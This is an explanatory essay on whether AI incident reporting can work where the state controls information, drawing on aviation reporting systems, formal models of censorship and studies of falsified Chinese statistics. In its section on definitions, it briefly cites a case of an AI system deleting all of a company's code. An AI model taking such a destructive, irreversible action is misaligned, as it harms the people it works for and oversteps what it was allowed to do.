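# Can AI incident reporting work where the state controls information?

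## What incident reporting does and what information control changes

An incident reporting system collects accounts of failures, passes them to people who can act on them, and combines them to find patterns. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had such systems for decades, but those for artificial intelligence are newer. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, grew out of work its founder, Sean McGregor, began in 2018. The first legal duties to report failures of general-purpose AI date from 2023.

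Much of the thinking about how to design AI incident reporting draws on American industries, where a pilot, a journalist or a plaintiff can talk about a failure without the regulator's approval. China builds some of the world's most advanced AI, and its government decides what the press and the internet may carry. Whether incident reporting can work there depends on three questions, which may have different answers: whether the authorities learn of a failure, whether other developers and users do, and whether anyone corrects it.

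### Incidents, hazards and near misses

A common starting point is a pair of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, call something an AI incident when "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm count:

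- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or condition that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not yet done so.

"Use" in this definition includes misuse, so an "incident" can be either an accident or misuse. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) gives examples of both. In one accident, an AI system deleted all of a company's code, and the fix is to change the tool or the permissions people gave it. In a case of misuse, fraudsters used AI to help carry out a $25.6 million scam, and the system may have worked as designed. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. For example, if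 an engineer had cancelled the deletion in time, the company would have lost nothing and would have had the same lesson to learn.

Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the AI Incident Database instead counts a "near harm event" as an incident, as do Wei and Heim. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes the same disagreement across regulations and databases. Two governments could therefore publish quite different incident counts for the same events.

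Near misses also tend to be easier to keep secret than harmful events. Victims, relatives or damaged property may bring a harmful event to light, but often only the people present know about a near miss. If they keep quiet, an outsider may find no trace of it.

### How a report becomes a correction

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. All 92 people on board died, according to NASA (2021). Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about a clearance on the same approach, but narrowly missed the mountain and landed. They told United, which told its own pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

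An incident report has to go through six steps to have its full effect. Someone notices the failure, records it and passes it upward. Someone else combines it with other reports. Someone with the power to correct the cause does so, and others who face the same risk hear about it. The United report reached only the company's own pilots.

The American response was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. Wei and Heim call it the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. The choice of recipient is central to the design, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, which gives them reason to keep things from it. The FAA therefore pays for the system, but it is run by NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, which has no such power.

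Anyone may file a report, though most come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two layers of protection for them, the first of which is secrecy. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back as a receipt, keeping no copy. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them in enforcement.

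The second layer covers violations that the FAA discovers some other way. It may still record a finding against the pilot, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it

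The stamped strip proves that last point, which gives pilots a selfish reason to report. The arrangement does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those reports, including names, to the investigators and the FAA.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and group reports of the same event, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They remove identifying details, code the selected reports in a common vocabulary and destroy the originals. Fewer than a fifth of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports.

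Few of these reports come directly from individuals. *參加「國際飛安自願報告系統2016年會」出國報告* (任 and 楊, 2017), a report on an international meeting by two staff members of Taiwan's aviation safety council, puts the direct share at 17%. Another 75% came through airlines' own safety programmes and 8% through a programme for air traffic controllers.

Even this many reports do not yield a rate. To calculate one, an analyst needs to know the reporting propensity (the share of real incidents that end up in the record) and the exposure (how much people use the system, and so how many chances for harm there are). Analysts can occasionally estimate the reporting propensity. Wei and Heim (2025), in a longer version of their paper, cite a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Usually the propensity is unknown, so a rise in reports may mean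 more danger or just more willingness to report. NASA (2017) accordingly describes its system as a way to pick up weak signals and generate hypotheses.

NASA has the least control over the correction step. It cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends alerts to those who can. It has sent more than 8,150 so far. After one alert about a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge the mark and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and set a date for the fix.

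任 and 楊 counted 2,212 alerts sent from 2006 to 2015 by the best-regarded system of its kind. Recipients responded to 939 of them, or about 42%. That figure is only a rough guide to how many problems were fixed, since a response doesn't mean a repair was made and recipients may make repairs without responding.

The last step is the most open. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database without names, and NASA (2021) says its products reach airlines, manufacturers, labour groups, researchers and the media, among others. 任 and 楊 report that Southwest Airlines asks for past reports about an airport before it opens a route there.

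Little of this exists for AI yet. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent. Even combining reports is difficult, because someone has to decide whether two accounts describe the same event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) treats a continuous episode as a single incident but keeps doubtful cases separate, because a wrong merge erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

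The aviation model may not fully carry over to AI. A cockpit crew usually knows when something went wrong and has a professional channel for reporting it. With AI, the one who knows about a failure may be the developer, the firm that built a product on the model, a user, or a victim who never knew that AI was involved. Wei and Heim draw a comparison with farm pesticides, where reports come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. If AI is more like pesticides than aircraft, it needs many reporting channels, and a state that wants to block reports has more places to do so.

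### Where information control acts

Information control is the state's power to decide what may be published, through censorship, licensing, secrecy law or punishment of people who speak. It can stop public disclosure, which makes a failure known outside the state and the organisation concerned, without stopping upward reporting, which informs a superior or regulator, as when an engineer tells a ministry. But control can also damage upward reporting, depending on whom it affects.

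| Who or what it touches | What control can do | Step most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The witness | Make it dangerous to describe a failure, so that people say nothing to anyone | Recording |
| The firm | Make its licence depend on official goodwill, so that it tells only the regulator, or keeps no record | Recording, telling others |
| The local official | Let one person silence local complaints and also decide what superiors hear | Passing up |
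| The press | Forbid a story, or allow it only if it stays local | Telling others, passing up |
| The database | Leave compilers with nothing to collect, or bar them from publishing totals | Combining |

The press is listed next to "passing up" because newspapers inform governments as well as readers. A minister can learn from a newspaper what a subordinate left out of a memo. A government that closes the press to keep the public calm loses that check on its own officials. Some governments try to keep the check without the publicity. They may use partial censorship, which allows some critical reporting, usually on local matters, but stops it above a chosen level. They may also commission internal reports (*neican* in Chinese), which journalists and others write for officials only.

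Control over the press also affects the databases. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning news outlets, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so a story that no outlet is allowed to print is unlikely to reach it.

In Chinese aviation, a single regulation covers both upward reporting and restricted disclosure. China has had a version of the American system since 2004, funded by the aviation authority and run by the Civil Aviation University of China. The Ministry of Transport's 2016 rules on civil aviation safety information (*民用航空安全信息管理规定*) require this system to be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. The system's operator must remove identifying details and may send warnings and bulletins to the industry.

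A compulsory track runs alongside it. After an urgent event, a company must telephone the local regulator at once. The local office must tell the regional office, which must tell the national one. A written report must follow within 12 hours if the event happened in China. The rules forbid anyone involved from concealing, falsifying or delaying reports.

The same rules leave publication of national and regional safety information to the regulators, and forbid companies and their staff to disclose safety information without authorisation. The penalties for unauthorised disclosure are the same as those for failing to report an event. A company faces a warning, official criticism or a fine of 10,000 yuan, rising to between 20,000 and 30,000 yuan in serious cases, and an individual can be fined up to 1,000 yuan.

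The Chinese ban may be more than simple suppression, since NASA also withholds information and the Chinese rules require that publication not discourage reporting. But NASA protects the names of people who report, whereas the Chinese ban covers the substance and binds everyone who works in the industry.

Reporting can grow within those limits. One Chinese airline told the 2016 meeting in Tianjin that voluntary reports from its staff had at least doubled every year for five years, to more than 5,000 in 2015. It reduced or waived penalties for crews who came forward first. These figures are the airline's own, and they count reports rather than problems fixed, but they suggest that state control of publication does not always stop people from reporting upward.

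Some evidence conflicts with this. 任 and 楊 name several countries where the law protects incident reporters from punishment, including the United States, South Korea and Australia, but China is not among them. *China seeks airline whistleblowers to highlight safety breaches* (Thomas, 2022) reports that in May 2022, after a fatal China Eastern crash, the Chinese regulator was urging frontline staff to "dare" to report hazards to their airlines.

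### Three audiences

The authorities, other developers and users, and the general public need different things from a report. A regulator needs to know who was responsible and where the incident happened, with enough detail to compel a repair. Another developer needs to know which safeguard failed and on what input, but doesn't need the names. Members of the public need enough information to stop using a product, claim compensation or press a reluctant official to act.

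Serving one audience can mean failing another, sometimes by design. The American aviation system withholds names from the regulator so that other pilots can learn what happened. Wei and Heim find that systems meant both to teach and to punish are rare, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer the facts. Under China's aviation rules, the authorities receive nearly all the information, other airlines receive the lessons that official channels pass on, and the public receives what the regulators choose to release.

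There can be honest reasons not to tell the public, at least for a while. Publishing a vulnerability, a software flaw that attackers could exploit, may help them before anyone has fixed it. Wei and Heim accept that sharing such information carries risks, but they regard sharing information about safety hazards as critical to learning.

Assessments of national systems can fail to distinguish between the audiences for incident reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks whether a state has an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses and published records of specific cases. These checks are useful, but another item on its list requires only formal arrangements for sharing information among institutions *or* for notifying the public. A government that shared every report among its ministries and with nobody else would therefore meet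 it.

### Silence without a censor

Companies hide failures for reasons unrelated to politics. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the firms best placed to document AI harms are also the most reluctant, because opposing lawyers could use a frank written account in a lawsuit. In March 2026 an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits pending. Many firms instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve part of the same purpose without using the word "harm". Wei and Heim note that regulators, too, may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on them.

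A failure's absence from the Chinese public record does not by itself show political suppression, because a Californian company might not have disclosed the same failure either. Better evidence would be a deletion order, someone punished for speaking about the failure, or a clear gap between what Chinese firms and similar firms elsewhere disclose about the same kind of failure.

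## Formal models of why rulers both want and limit news of failure

Since the mid-2000s, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of the trade-off rulers face between keeping the public calm and using the press to check on officials. The modeller assumes what a ruler, officials and citizens each know and want, then works out what they would do. A model can't show how any real government behaves, but it shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on. The assumption about whether a ruler who censors bad news still hears it matters a lot for incident reporting.

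### The trouble with a secret monitor

In *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2007) model a ruler who relies on officials to provide public goods such as infrastructure and education. A project succeeds only if the ruler chose the right policy and the official worked hard. The ruler sees the country's total output but not which officials did badly, so needs a trustworthy report on each one.

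One possible source of news about failure is a secret agency that reports only to the ruler. But the agency may collude with the officials it monitors. An official who has failed stands to lose a bonus, and will pay the agency up to that amount to hide the failure. By assumption, the agency can hide failures but cannot invent them. To keep the agency honest, the ruler must pay it at least as much for revealing a failure as the official would pay to hide it.

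Honest monitoring costs the ruler more with a secret agency than with a free press. Let k be what hard work costs the official, and v the chance that the ruler's policy is right. A hard-working official succeeds with probability v, so hard work is worthwhile only if the bonus for success is at least k/v. With a free press, the ruler pays this bonus only after a success, which costs v × k/v = k on average. With a secret agency, the ruler pays k/v every time, to the official after a success and to the agency after a failure. In the paper's example, k is 2 and v is 0.4, so honest monitoring costs 2 per official with a free press and 5 with an agency.

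Free media are cheaper because many competing outlets cannot easily agree to suppress a story, but their reports also reach the public. Each citizen in the model knows their own income but not how many others are doing badly. Unhappy citizens stay at home because joining a failed revolt would leave them worse off. When the media report a failure, everyone learns that the ruler is incompetent and knows that everyone else has learned it too, which game theorists call common knowledge. Citizens can then coordinate, and in the model they overthrow the ruler.

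Competent rulers have nothing to fear in this model, because it assumes they never choose a wrong policy. A less able ruler can allow a free press, pay a secret agency to monitor officials, or censor the press and not monitor officials at all. The choice depends on how much the ruler would lose by being overthrown. Oil raises that loss because the revenue goes to whoever holds power, however badly officials perform.

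Suppose bad news has a one-in-five chance of getting out despite censorship. At the paper's illustrative values, its formulas then imply that the ruler chooses a free press when oil revenue is below about 0.9, no monitoring between 0.9 and 7, and a secret agency above 7. On the same scale, taxes from a well-run economy bring in 8. In the middle range, officials do no work, and the ruler prefers not to know which of them failed.

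The model doesn't predict cover-ups. A ruler who uses an agency bears the cost of paying enough to prevent collusion, so collusion never occurs. Cover-ups would follow if a ruler underpaid the monitors, which seems likely enough in practice but goes beyond the model.

An incident reporting office that answers only to the state resembles the secret agency. This comparison is an inference, since the model contains no safety regulators. In Chinese aviation, for example, someone in any office that passes an urgent report upward could agree to keep quiet. Egorov and colleagues note that some dictators ran several security services that spied on each other, which made collusion harder but was expensive and raised the risk of leaks.

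### What the oil data can show

If the model is right, media should be less free in oil-rich countries, especially where people have few other ways to hold a government to account. Egorov and colleagues tested this with data for 1993 to 2004. They measured oil by proven reserves and media freedom by the press index of Freedom House, an American organisation, reversed so that 100 is the freest score.

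Their most demanding test uses country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself in other years. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as religion or colonial history. They also controlled for changes that affect every country in a given year, such as the oil price.

In non-democracies, reserves that were 10% larger were associated with a media freedom score about 0.4 points lower, or about 0.3 points lower in the version published in 2009. This difference is small, but reserves vary hugely between countries, and by the earlier estimate, doubling them is associated with a score 2.8 points lower. The association weakens as a country's democracy score rises and disappears at the top of the scale.

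This is decent evidence that oil and censorship go together, but weaker evidence for why they do. The study includes no direct observations of officials bribing monitors and no measure of what rulers knew. Rulers might instead use oil money to buy off critics, which would produce the same pattern. Egorov and colleagues reply that the link holds after controlling for national income and the size of government. Fixed effects also remove only factors that stay constant, so they would not account for a government that increased both oil exploration and censorship in the same years.

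A second set of regressions comes closest to testing the mechanism. Freer media was associated with better World Bank ratings for government effectiveness and regulatory quality, again with country fixed effects. This may be because a free press keeps officials working, as in the model, but better-run governments may also be more willing to tolerate a free press.

### Reporting up to a limit

A single press score for a whole country does not distinguish a story about a county hospital from one about the head of state. The model has the same limitation because its press is either free or censored. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) studies partial censorship. The derivation below follows an earlier draft, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen 2009).

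This model has a central government, many local officials and many communities. Each community does well or badly, depending partly on whether its official is honest and partly on national conditions such as economic growth. Let d be the share of communities that do badly. Journalists report bad outcomes until the reported share reaches a cut-off, c, which the government set in advance. Censors then block further stories, so the reported share is min(d, c), the smaller of the two.

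Suppose 1,000 sites provide some service and c is 0.15, so that censors allow at most 150 stories.

| Sites that fail | Failures the press reports | Failures that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 450 | 150 | 300 |

Anyone who counts 150 stories, including the government, knows only that at least 150 sites failed. Lorentzen assumes that a censoring government does not learn the true level either, and cannot identify all the officials whose communities did badly. He acknowledges that real governments have other sources, and means the model to cover only the corruption those sources miss.

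The government accepts this lack of information because it also leaves discontented communities unsure of their numbers. At 100 stories they know they are too few to win, but at 150 they cannot tell whether they are a minority or close to half the country.

However, the limit has to be surprisingly low, because people who see the count stop will suspect that many more sites have failed. Suppose national conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between the best and the worst, honest officials halve the number of failures, and a revolt's chance of success equals the share of communities that join it. By the draft's formula, a discontented community that saw 150 stories would then act as if about 356 sites had failed. So if people will tolerate at most 356 openly reported failures, the government must stop the count at about 150.

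Lorentzen finds signs of this policy in China. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* revealed that faulty blood collection had infected whole villages in Henan with HIV, often with the complicity of local officials. In 2007 a television journalist exposed forced labour in the brick kilns of Shanxi. The Central Propaganda Department, the Communist Party body that directs the media, often let reporters investigate a subject for a time, then told them to stop. According to Lorentzen's interviews, producers of one investigative programme on state television could not exceed a set percentage of negative stories.

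This evidence comes from interviews and well-known cases, and it ends in 2008. It shows that officials rationed bad news, but not that they used an exact national cut-off. Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2014), in *State Censorship*, cite an analysis of Chinese media directives from 2007 to 2013, most of which were outright bans on covering particular events. Firms may also censor more than the government wants. Talgatova's (2026) review of the field, *Information Control in Autocracies*, describes research on Russia in which private media companies removed anti-regime advertisements without explicit orders. If companies do this where a government wants local criticism, reporting will stop short of the cut-off and the government will lose news it meant to allow.

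One editor gave Lorentzen a different reason for the short reporting windows, saying that the longer journalists cover an incident, the more likely they are to move from the bare facts to the underlying causes. Lorentzen concedes that his model does not fully capture this. It may be the more worrying reason for incident reporting, because a censor who allows news of an accident but stops discussion of its causes withholds much of what other operators need to avoid the same failure.

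### What the limit costs

Censorship also makes officials harder to discipline. Let g be an official's gain from misconduct, and let q be the chance that the press reports on a dishonest official's community. Honest conduct cuts the risk of a bad outcome by a fraction e, so an honest official still faces a chance of (1 − e) × q. Misconduct therefore raises the chance of exposure by e × q. A penalty p deters it if p × e × q is at least g, and the lowest penalty that works is

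p = g / (e × q)

Suppose g = 1, e = 0.5, and national conditions, s, are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A dishonest official's community does badly with probability s. Without censorship, the press reports every bad outcome, so q is the average of s, which is 0.5. The penalty is 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4.

Now set c at 0.15. If the other officials are honest, the share of communities doing badly is 0.5 × s, so the count reaches the limit whenever s is above 0.3. Below that point the dishonest official's chance of exposure is still s. Above it, the official's community fails with probability s and the press covers that failure with probability 0.15 / (0.5 × s). The two multiply to 0.3, however bad conditions get. Averaging over all values of s gives

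q = 0.3²/2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.255

and the penalty rises to 1 / (0.5 × 0.255), or about 7.8.

Some of these penalties fall on honest officials who were unlucky. The press reports on 25% of honest officials without censorship and about 13% with it. Censorship makes punishments harsher but proportionally rarer, so an honest official's expected loss is 1 in both cases, and the government must raise salaries by that much to keep people in the job. Censorship still costs the government more, because Lorentzen assumes that harsh penalties are disproportionately expensive to impose. If the expense rises with the square of the penalty, for instance, the average cost per official goes from 4 to about 7.8.

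Officials in this model cannot hide anything, so whether a failure reaches the press depends only on luck and the censor. Real officials can try to conceal failures, and one who faces a penalty of 7.8 has nearly twice as much reason to do so as one who faces a penalty of 4. If concealment then halved the chance of exposure, the formula would give a penalty of about 15.7, and officials would have even more reason to conceal. This escalation is an inference from combining the penalty formula with the collusion argument, and neither model contains it. It fits Lorentzen's observation that most investigative stories in China drew objections only from the local governments they exposed.

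The American aviation system waives some penalties in exchange for reports. The government in Lorentzen's model has no reason to do that, because its news comes from journalists rather than from the people at fault.

### When news escapes the censor

The 2014 article adds information that the government cannot control, such as news on the internet. Lorentzen shows that this information may lead to less media freedom.

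Kocak and Kıbrıs (2022), in *Social Media and Press Freedom*, explain that Lorentzen treats online news as a substitute for the traditional press. The government needs to keep the total that citizens learn at a safe level, so it allows less in the newspapers as more comes out online. In the example of 1,000 sites, if 60 failures would become known anyway, the press could report only 90 others, and citizens would be no better informed than before.

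Kocak and Kıbrıs think that social media amplifies small news outlets rather than replacing large ones. In their model, a government can no longer tolerate a few independent outlets with small audiences, because readers will share what those outlets publish on social media. It must either silence them too or give up control of the media. Its choice depends on how valuable holding office is compared with the cost of that control.

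They also looked at 160 countries from 2000 to 2015. Wider internet access was associated with more press freedom in countries whose press was free in 2000, and with less in countries whose press was partly free. They found no statistically significant relationship in countries whose press was not free, a group that includes China. The data therefore do not show whether Lorentzen's prediction holds for China, the country he had in mind.

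In a more recent model, *Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026), the government chooses how hard it is to get around the firewall that blocks foreign websites. If it is easy, opponents of the regime get around it and read independent news, while supporters stay with state propaganda. The opponents go along with the regime when the independent news is good, and the supporters do so anyway. The looser firewall therefore gets the regime more compliance than it could get by blocking everyone.

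Shadmehr and Bernhardt reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In their model, citizens treat silence as a possible sign of hidden bad news, so heavy censorship makes them more suspicious when no bad news is reported. A ruler would gain by committing to censor slightly less, because silence would then be more reassuring. But the commitment is hard to keep, because once bad news arrives the ruler is tempted to suppress it.

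Their ruler also sees everything that the media discover before deciding what to censor, so the government loses no knowledge by censoring. In Lorentzen's model, censorship keeps the government from seeing anything above the cut-off, and in the model by Egorov and colleagues, the ruler can still get the knowledge by paying more for it. These are assumptions about whether a private channel exists and how honest it is, not findings about real governments. China's internal reports are an attempt to build such a channel, and how well it works is an empirical question that the models leave open.

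### Carrying the models over to AI

These models describe corrupt or idle officials, so applying them to AI takes some inference. They fit best when the central government can blame a failure on a company or a local office. Suppose a county hospital lets an AI system sort emergency patients without supervision, and some are harmed. The central government gains from hearing about it, can punish those responsible, and loses little if the public hears too. Censorship research offers some support. Talgatova cites a 2018 study by Shao, which found that Chinese censors were more tolerant of some criticism of performance than of challenges to the Party's political primacy.

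A failure that implicates national policy is different because news of the harm also reflects on the ruler's judgement. This would be the case if the national regulator had approved the system, or the leadership had told every hospital to adopt it. In the model by Egorov and colleagues, such news is what brings rulers down. Lorentzen states that partial censorship works only if the government can confine reporting to local outcomes and keep journalists from freely criticising national politics.

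AI may make that line hard to maintain. In Lorentzen's model, one bad outcome reveals little about the rest of the country, so the government can tolerate press reports of it. But if 1,000 hospitals run the same model with the same fault, readers may learn from the first story that all of them are affected. The government then has reason to stop the coverage much earlier, or to present the fault as one hospital's misuse. The second response would let the news out but lead people to fix the wrong problem. The line can also move, since a subject such as public health can start out unpolitical and become political in a crisis, as Talgatova notes.

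One objection is that hardly any AI failure could start a revolt, so a ruler who thought as these models suppose would let the press report nearly all of them. The objection has some merit, since Egorov and colleagues say that if even competent rulers sometimes made mistakes, citizens would forgive an occasional failure. On that view, rulers should be able to allow a lot of reporting on ordinary AI accidents. Where they don't, they probably have motives that the models omit, such as protecting a favoured industry or avoiding embarrassment abroad.

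The models also omit much of what an incident reporting system is for. Their penalties work by changing a choice, such as whether to steal or shirk. An engineer who does not know about a fault has made no such choice, and a heavier penalty mostly gives that engineer a reason to keep quiet after finding it. Near misses do not appear in the models, because only bad outcomes count as news. The models also include no other developers who could learn from a report and no step at which someone repairs the system. A government in Lorentzen's model could punish the right official every time and still leave the same fault unrepaired at the other 999 sites.

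## Statistical studies of falsified official figures

The models do not establish how much bad news officials hide or alter before it reaches their superiors. Nobody can count hidden reports, so economists look for signs of falsification in official figures. They check for a break in the figures at a limit that officials had reason to stay under, or compare the figures with a measurement that officials did not control. None of this work concerns AI, but much of it concerns Chinese local officials, who would also handle any AI incident reports on their way to Beijing.

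### Death ceilings

In 2004 China began giving each province "death ceilings", or caps on different categories of accidental death. Exceeding a cap would hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared each province's reported deaths with its caps. They found a sharp break in the reported figures at the cap in every category.

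The break suggests altered counts because accidents depend partly on luck. Safer roads and mines lower a province's expected total, but they don't give officials control over whether the year ends one death below the cap or one above it. Suppose 60 annual totals fall within five deaths of a cap. Luck alone would put about 30 on each side. If 50 are below and 10 above, something else has probably moved about 20 of them below the cap. Altering counts produces this cluster just under the cap, which real improvement would not, because it lowers totals generally.

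Officials could produce a similar break without lying if they saw the count nearing the cap in November and closed dangerous mines until January. Fisman and Wang call the pattern "suggestive of manipulation", which seems about right. The method also misses tampering away from the cap, such as a province reporting 80 deaths instead of 95 when the cap is 100.

The policy may still have saved lives. Reported accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives. But those incentives also gave the officials more reason to hide deaths, so some of the extra decline may be due to underreporting.

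Researchers can't tell from a break in provincial totals who changed the count, whether Beijing suspected it, or whether anyone removed the hazard. Histories of particular accidents, such as those in coal mines, are better evidence on these questions. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman drew the general lesson that people who give safety inspectors incentives should expect the inspectors both to make things safer and to manipulate their performance measures.

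### Automatic pollution monitors

China's air pollution data offer a clearer test, because the government changed who handled the readings but kept the same instruments. Local environmental bureaus used to collect the readings and send them to the central authorities, who did not validate them. Cleaner air was a central government target, so local officials had a motive to falsify the readings. They could leave out the worst hours or write down lower numbers.

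Under the new system, readings went to the central government and the public in real time, and a mismatch between neighbouring stations triggered an alert. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) studied the effect on reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). The existing PM10 equipment stayed in place, so a new type of sensor can't explain a change in the readings.

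The government required 74 cities to switch to the system by 1 January 2013, another 116 by 1 January 2014 and the remaining 177 by November 2014. The last group had no earlier daily data, so the study covers 654 stations in 123 cities from the first two groups. It compares each station's readings just before and just after its city switched. It also compares cities that switched at the start of 2013 with cities that had not yet switched, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a smoggy winter.

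Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre at the switch, or 35% of the later average of 99.5. Where the air held 99.5 micrograms, the old system would have reported about 64.5. The comparison with cities that had not yet switched shows readings 24% to 32% higher over the following year. The version Greenstone and colleagues published in 2022 also gives a lasting increase of 35%.

Several checks suggest that the air itself had not become dirtier:

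- NASA satellites measure how much sunlight airborne particles block, and this did not change at the switch.
- Readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities showed no significant jump either.
- Some cities switched early and might have picked a convenient date, but the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline.

More than 90% of the time, PM10 determined the index that the central government used to judge a city's air. At the switch, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Officials therefore seem to have altered mainly the PM10 figures, which most affected how their city was judged.

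Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and it was statistically significant in 33. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more. Cities where courts had convicted more civil servants of corruption did not clearly under-report more, which suggests that pressure to meet the target mattered more than general dishonesty.

The public also learned more about pollution. Online searches for anti-pollution masks tripled after the switch to automated monitoring, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. Automation came with a lot of publicity about pollution, so the study can't show how much of this was a response to the better numbers. Still, a state that controls the press had chosen to publish hourly readings that reflected badly on it. Outside measurement helped bring that about. From 2008 the US embassy in Beijing posted its own hourly readings,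 which were typically higher than the official ones and made people doubt the official figures.

The study measures the distortion well but does not establish what the central government had known. The government presumably suspected something, since one purpose of the reform was to close the gap between reported and true pollution.

### How officials adapted

Some officials interfered with the instruments instead. In 2016, police in Xi'an arrested environmental officials accused of blocking a station's equipment with cotton thread. AFP's *Chinese officials 'interfered' with air pollution data* (2016) cites a local newspaper's report that abnormal readings had alerted the national authorities. Two years later, inspectors found "mist cannons" spraying water near a monitor in Jiangxi, according to Caixin Global's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018).

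Some cities responded to automated monitoring legally, by cleaning the air around the monitors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, used nationwide satellite estimates of pollution from 2008 to 2017. After automation, pollution within three kilometres of a monitor was 3.2% lower than in unmonitored areas, and this gap was larger in cities that had falsified data before automation. The effect on cities as a whole was small and statistically insignificant. Yang and colleagues also found 121 documents from 72 cities that set out measures near monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust suppression.

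This is the best evidence here on correction, and it's discouraging. China's air improved over these years, and Greenstone and colleagues think reliable data helped. But getting accurate readings to top officials did not, on its own, do much for people who lived far from a monitor.

In 2016 the central government also replaced the cities with six private firms as operators of the stations. The environment ministry paid the firms, and each covered cities in several provinces to keep it from getting close to local officials. But cities could still hire the same firms for other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2025) found that the probability that a city had given its own monitoring firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%.

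After these contracts, reported pollution fell but pollution measured by satellite did not. Cities also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against companies within 15 kilometres of a monitor, compared with companies further away. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, and the study found no effect where leaders were too old. This counts against the innocent explanation that cities hired firms already working there because it was convenient.

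This looks like the collusion that the ruler in Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's model must pay to prevent. The evidence is circumstantial, because nobody has produced a written bargain, and Fisman and colleagues acknowledge that satellite measurements are much less precise than ground measurements. The episode still suggests that a local official can influence whoever maintains an instrument, even when its readings formally bypass that official.

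### Growth figures and night lights

In the studies discussed so far, the central government was the one deceived. When a national government falsifies its own figures, it has no superior to install a monitor, so outsiders need an independent measure. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses satellite images of lights at night, which tend to brighten as an economy grows and are hard to fake.

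Martinez did not assume that light translates into output at any fixed rate. The test is whether the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. In simplified form, the relationship is

log(GDP) = a + (b + c × autocracy) × log(light)

where a positive c means that reported GDP rises faster for the same light. Suppose 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and 4.05% more in autocracies. The ratio is 1.35, which Martinez would read as a 35% overstatement of growth.

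Data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 suggest that autocracies overstate their economic growth by roughly 35%. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, an autocracy would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), estimated that growth was inflated by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, so the size of the effect depends on the specification.

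Martinez controlled for economic structure, urbanisation and electrification, among other things, because autocracies could have different kinds of economies whose growth produces less light. The difference remained. More convincingly, the difference grows when governments have more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. Martinez also told the Harris School of Public Policy that the inflated figures are concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Autocracies tend not to inflate figures that third parties can check, such as international trade.

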